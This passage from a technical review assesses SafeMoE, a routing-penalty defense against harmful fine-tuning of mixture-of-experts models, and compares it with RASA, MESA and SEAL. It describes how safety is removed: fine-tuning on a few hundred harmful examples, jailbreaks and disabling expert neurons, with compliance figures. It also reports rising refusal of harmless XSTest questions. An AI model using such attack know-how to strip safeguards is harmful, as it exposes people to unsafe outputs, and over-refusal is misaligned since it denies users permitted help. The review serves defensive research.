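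### Refusals of harmless requests

Kim and colleagues don't measure how often the protected models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmfulness score. The accuracy results rule out that extreme, since the models still summarize dialogues and write SQL. But those tasks contain few requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

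SafeMoE may make models overcautious. It raises the probability of the experts that the aligned model favors on harmful requests, and if those experts promote refusal, they may do so on borderline requests too. Whether this happens is an open question that a fairly simple test could answer. *RASA* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for MoE models, describes a related problem. In its experiments, full-parameter safety training could meet the safety objective without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers. A low harmfulness score can therefore come from a change in routing that leaves those experts unchanged.

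### Newer models

The ICLR abstract repeats the preprint's main figures. The conference slides add the experiment that restored the original routing, but their comparison with other defenses covers the same three small models. All eight models in the SafeMoE experiments date from 2024 or 2025.

Newer MoE models remain vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. In *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026), training on 300 harmful examples raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 20.7% to 77.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 5.8% to 53.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These figures aren't directly comparable with SafeMoE's, because the attack, the test requests and the judge all differ. *SEAL* tests its own defense, which trains the shared experts, and does not include SafeMoE in its main comparison. SafeMoE appears to have no published results on models of this generation.

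## Testing whether safety survives when the routing does

Low routing drift means that harmful requests still reach the experts that handled them in the aligned model. Those experts may respond differently after fine-tuning, so a model can keep its routing and still stop refusing them. How easily that happens depends on where in the model refusal arises. SafeMoE assumes that refusal depends heavily on which experts run. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that routers choose experts mostly by topic, and that refusal arises inside the experts that any request on that topic would reach.

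### What routers respond to

Zhang and colleagues base this view on three experiments, each of which compares the routing of two texts. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, averaged over layers and tokens. In two of the experiments, they also count how many of a layer's eight most-used experts are the same for both texts.

In one experiment, the researchers give the model the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and record the routing over the answer. For comparison, they also record the routing over refusals of different harmful requests. In another, they add a prefix to harmless coding and translation tasks that makes the model refuse them. In the last, they pair each of seven harmful requests with a hand-written harmless one of similar wording, such as plans to ruin a city and plans to build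 a beautiful one.

| Comparison | JS divergence | Experts in common, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and compliance, same request: gpt-oss | 0.043 | 7.92 |
| Refusals of different requests: gpt-oss | 0.247 | 5.34 |
| Refusal and compliance, same request: Qwen3-30B | 0.014 | 7.18 |
| Refusals of different requests: Qwen3-30B | 0.349 | 6.71 |
| Refusal and compliance, same request: DeepSeek-V2 | 0.005 | 7.84 |
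| Refusals of different requests: DeepSeek-V2 | 0.031 | 5.79 |
| Coding tasks with and without the refusal prefix | 0.010 | 7.04 |
| Translation tasks with and without the refusal prefix | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.338 | 2.93 |
| Harmful request and its harmless counterpart | 0.101 | |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.236 | |
| Random pairs of harmless requests | 0.228 | |

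In every comparison, a change of topic moves the routing more than a change of behavior or intent. The contrast is weakest for intent, where matched pairs differ by over 40% as much as random pairs do. Seven pairs is a small sample, and some of that difference may come from the changed words themselves. But averaging over tokens understates the effect, because requests that share an opening such as "Give me some plans to" have identical routing until the first word that differs. SafeMoE measures routing only at the last token, where the difference could be larger.

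### Small changes of route can still matter

The experiment with two answers to one request can't test the routing that SafeMoE protects, which is the routing of the request's last token. A language model reads from left to right, so the answer can't affect that routing, and it is the same in both runs. The experiment shows that a model uses much the same experts to write a refusal as to write a compliant answer, but it doesn't show what determines which one it writes.

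All three experiments also measure routing without changing it, whereas the restored-routing experiment changed it and the fine-tuned model became less harmful. These findings are compatible if routers respond mainly to topic and slightly to harm, and the slight response to harm affects refusals. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that routers send harmful requests to a separate group of refusal experts.

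The size of the drift also counts against that picture. The largest drift in OLMoE after fine-tuning on summaries was a KL divergence of about 0.001. For small changes, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so this drift is roughly 0.00025 in JS terms. The JS divergence between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts was 0.101, about 400 times larger. The comparison is rough because the models and tokens differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning doesn't put harmful requests on the routes of harmless ones. Any effect of the drift on refusals must come from much smaller changes in which experts run and how much weight they get.

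Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, give a better idea of how much routing can matter. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of jailbreak, then made the trained model use the original model's routing while it read each prompt. The share of harmless answers, which training had raised from 10–47% to 99–100%, fell to 54–61%. Restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the jailbreak. The rest must have come from other changes, probably including changes to the experts. The experiment used safety training rather than harmful fine-tuning, so the proportions may not carry over to SafeMoE.

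### Broad expert use in Mixtral

In some models it is hard to find a small group of experts that handles harmful requests. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded which experts Mixtral 8x7B used on ten harmful and ten benign prompts. The model has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. Siddiky classed 216 of them as used about equally on both kinds of prompt, 22 as favored on benign prompts and 18 on harmful ones. Covering 80% of the routing on harmful prompts took 174 experts, not far below the 205 needed if the model used every expert equally.

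A few experts still seemed to affect refusals. When Siddiky disabled the five experts most favored on benign prompts, refusals on 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. Disabling a different five, chosen by how sensitive the model's loss was to their router weights, lowered refusals from 34 to 22. These results are tentative because the unaltered model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a gap about as large as the effects, and Siddiky reports no comparison with disabling five random experts. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the usual way of finding safety-critical experts, because the model used the first five more on benign prompts than on harmful ones.

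Mixtral may be unusual. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) also found fewer apparent safety experts in Mixtral than in OLMoE or gpt-oss. It attributes this to Mixtral having only eight large experts per layer, so each must handle varied material, while OLMoE's 64 small experts can specialize.

Yet SafeMoE worked on the larger Mixtral 8x22B, which also has eight experts per layer. Kim and colleagues report that this model's harmfulness score was 8 with the penalty and 78 without it. If its refusals also depend on many experts, SafeMoE must be protecting more than a small group of safety-critical experts.

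### When the experts themselves change

On three models whose experts Zhang and colleagues had altered, SafeMoE lowered the average rate of high-quality harmful answers only from 61.2% to 46.2%.

The penalty directly constrains only routing, so it can send harmful requests to experts that have learned to comply. It indirectly constrains most experts, because their outputs feed into the routers in the layers above. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 15-point reduction to the penalty limiting how far the experts could change. But the penalty can't constrain the experts in the last layer, because they have no router above them.

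Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights, which the attacker SafeMoE is designed to stop doesn't have. A company can also keep the experts from changing by training only the attention blocks, as Kim and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about experts that can change.

The full fine-tuning run on OLMoE is the exception, because the penalty preserved refusals there even though harmful examples could retrain the experts. However, those examples were not chosen to get around the defense. Together with the result from Zhang and colleagues, this run shows that experts can fail under SafeMoE but do not always.

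### Another explanation of SafeMoE's success

SafeMoE's penalty matches router scores in every layer, which may also keep the model's internal representation of a harmful request from changing. Part of SafeMoE's success may therefore come from this stable representation rather than from routing. This is an inference from how the penalty works, and Kim and colleagues did not test it.

A router computes its scores from the token's vector, so keeping the scores fixed during training also keeps part of the vector fixed. This constrains only a few of the vector's directions, but some of them probably carry information about harm, since the matched requests indicate that routers respond somewhat to harmful intent. The LoRA matrices are also small, so a change to them that preserves the scores in all 16 layers, on 100 different instructions, may leave much of the rest of the vector unchanged too.

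On this account, the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, and its experts receive much the same vectors that used to produce a refusal. Stable routing would then be partly a by-product of keeping those vectors stable. This would help explain why SafeMoE worked on Mixtral and under full fine-tuning, where keeping the vectors stable would also limit changes to the experts in lower layers. This account can't be the whole explanation, because the restored-routing experiment reduced harmfulness without undoing the changes to attention.

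An experiment could separate the two explanations by forcing a model fine-tuned with SafeMoE to use, on each harmful request, the routing of a model fine-tuned without it. If SafeMoE works by preserving routes, harmfulness should rise most of the way back to its level after ordinary fine-tuning. If it works by preserving the representation, the model should still refuse most of the requests it refused before. The experiment also needs random routing changes of the same size, to show how much damage comes from disruption alone.

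A training version of this test would penalize changes to the router's input vector only in directions that don't affect routing. Routing could then drift while most of the representation changed little. If this protected refusals as well as SafeMoE does, preserving routing could hardly be the main reason SafeMoE works, and a similar penalty might also work on dense models.

### Defenses that train the experts

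Three methods from 2026 change the experts rather than relying on the original routing alone. All three are applied before a customer's fine-tuning, so a company could in principle use one first and take the result as SafeMoE's aligned model.

RASA, Liang and colleagues' method, retrains the experts that let jailbreaks succeed. It starts with pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. RASA then selects the experts that run more often on the jailbreaks than on the plain requests. Liang and colleagues call these experts "safety-critical", a term SafeMoE uses for experts that support refusal. RASA freezes the routers and trains only the selected experts, about 10–15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to send jailbreaks along the same routes as the plain requests,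 using a KL penalty much like SafeMoE's. RASA alternates between these two steps.

On OLMoE, training on all three kinds of jailbreak raised the share of harmless answers from 10–47% to 98–100%. Liang and colleagues then swapped experts between models to test whether the repaired experts caused the improvement. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut the share from 100% to 31%, while returning an equal number of random experts to theirs cut it only to 92%. Moving just the repaired experts into the original model raised its share from 10% to 74%. These swaps are good evidence that the weights of a few experts can largely determine whether a model refuses.

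RASA also lost only 4 to 6 points when the researchers restored the original routing. The comparison with full-parameter training is slightly biased in RASA's favor, because RASA had changed the routing much less and so there was less to restore.

In Liang and colleagues' comparison, OLMoE with SafeMoE gave harmless answers to between 18% and 53% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the original model did. SafeMoE aims to preserve refusals that an aligned model already has, so this isn't a failure at its own task. But a company can't expect it to fix the aligned model's existing weaknesses.

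MESA spreads the work of refusing across more experts, so that safety depends less on any few of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank the experts by how often they run on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. They found little to gain from further training of the experts that harmful requests already use most, while changing rarely used ones damaged the model's general ability. MESA therefore gives each expert a cost:

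C(f) = 1 / ((f + a)(100 − f)²)

Here f is the expert's percentile rank, with 0 for the most used, and a is a constant that keeps the cost finite at f = 0. If a is small, the cost is lowest for experts about a third of the way down the ranking. MESA balances this cost against the model's existing pattern of expert use, trains the experts it selects, and adjusts the routers to send harmful requests to them.

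On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA raised the safety rate on a set of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak from 43.4% to 90.9%. Ordinary safety training reached 77.7% but cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.0% to 16.2%, while MESA raised it to 66.1%. The advantage was smaller on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where one other method was slightly safer on WildJailbreak, and MESA lowered the model's score by about six points on a coding test and nearly five on a set of hard science questions. These main results cover harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they don't show whether spreading safety out makes it harder to remove by fine-tuning.

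SEAL avoids the router by training the shared experts. Meng and colleagues add LoRA matrices to these experts and train them on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, changing at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. A variant, SEAL++, discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harmful content.

Meng and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning by an attacker who controls the whole training run and so could leave out SafeMoE's penalty. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with after training on 300 harmful examples.

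| Model | No added defense | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 86.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 94.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.2 | 47.1 | 33.8 |

Every model did better with the defense, but most gains were modest, and even in the best result the model still answered a third of harmful requests. SEAL also needs shared experts of a reasonable size. Qwen3.5 has a small one, and when an attacker disabled neurons in its routed experts, it complied with 13.2% of harmful requests with SEAL and 5.9% without it. Mixtral has no shared experts, so SEAL can't be used there.

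The abstract of the SEAL paper reports that combining SEAL with "router-level defenses" lowered attack success to 4.8%, but that test did not include SafeMoE. The 4.8% result came from training the shared experts of Qwen1.5-MoE together with three routed experts per layer, chosen by a procedure based on RASA. The attack consisted of plain harmful requests to a model with disabled neurons, with no harmful fine-tuning. Attack success was 25.9% when only the routed experts were trained and 16.6% when only the shared experts were, which supports training both kinds, at least on Qwen1.5-MoE. Meng and colleagues leave tests with router defenses such as SafeMoE to future work.

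### Checks before accepting a fine-tuned model

A company that uses SafeMoE can compare each fine-tuned model with the original aligned model and, where possible, with a model fine-tuned on the same data without SafeMoE. It should reject any model that gives too many harmful answers, even if the model's routing has drifted very little.

1. **Drift.** Measure it on harmful requests outside the penalty set, as during training. High drift is a reason to investigate, but low drift isn't enough to accept the model.
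2. **Unfamiliar harmful requests.** Use topics and wordings unlike those in the penalty set, including jailbreaks, and score the answers with more than one judge. Running the aligned model on the same requests separates damage done by fine-tuning from weaknesses that were already there.
3. **Changes in the experts.** Compare the weights of all experts, including shared ones. If the run was meant to freeze them, any difference is an error. If it trained them, give the old and new experts the same input vectors and compare their outputs, since a small change in weights can have a large effect. Putting the old experts back and repeating the harmful requests will show whether the new ones weakened refusals.
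4. **Refusal of harmless requests.** XSTest, a public test, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, refusals of such questions rose from 17% to 22% for OLMoE with SafeMoE and from 5% to 23% for Qwen3. Those models trained on jailbreak data and not on a customer's task, so the penalty may not be the cause, but the increase for Qwen3 is large enough to make this check worthwhile.
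5. **Task score.** Compare it with the score from ordinary fine-tuning on examples held out of the training file. If the loss is more than one point, raise τ and repeat all the checks, because a weaker penalty may also let harmful answers return.
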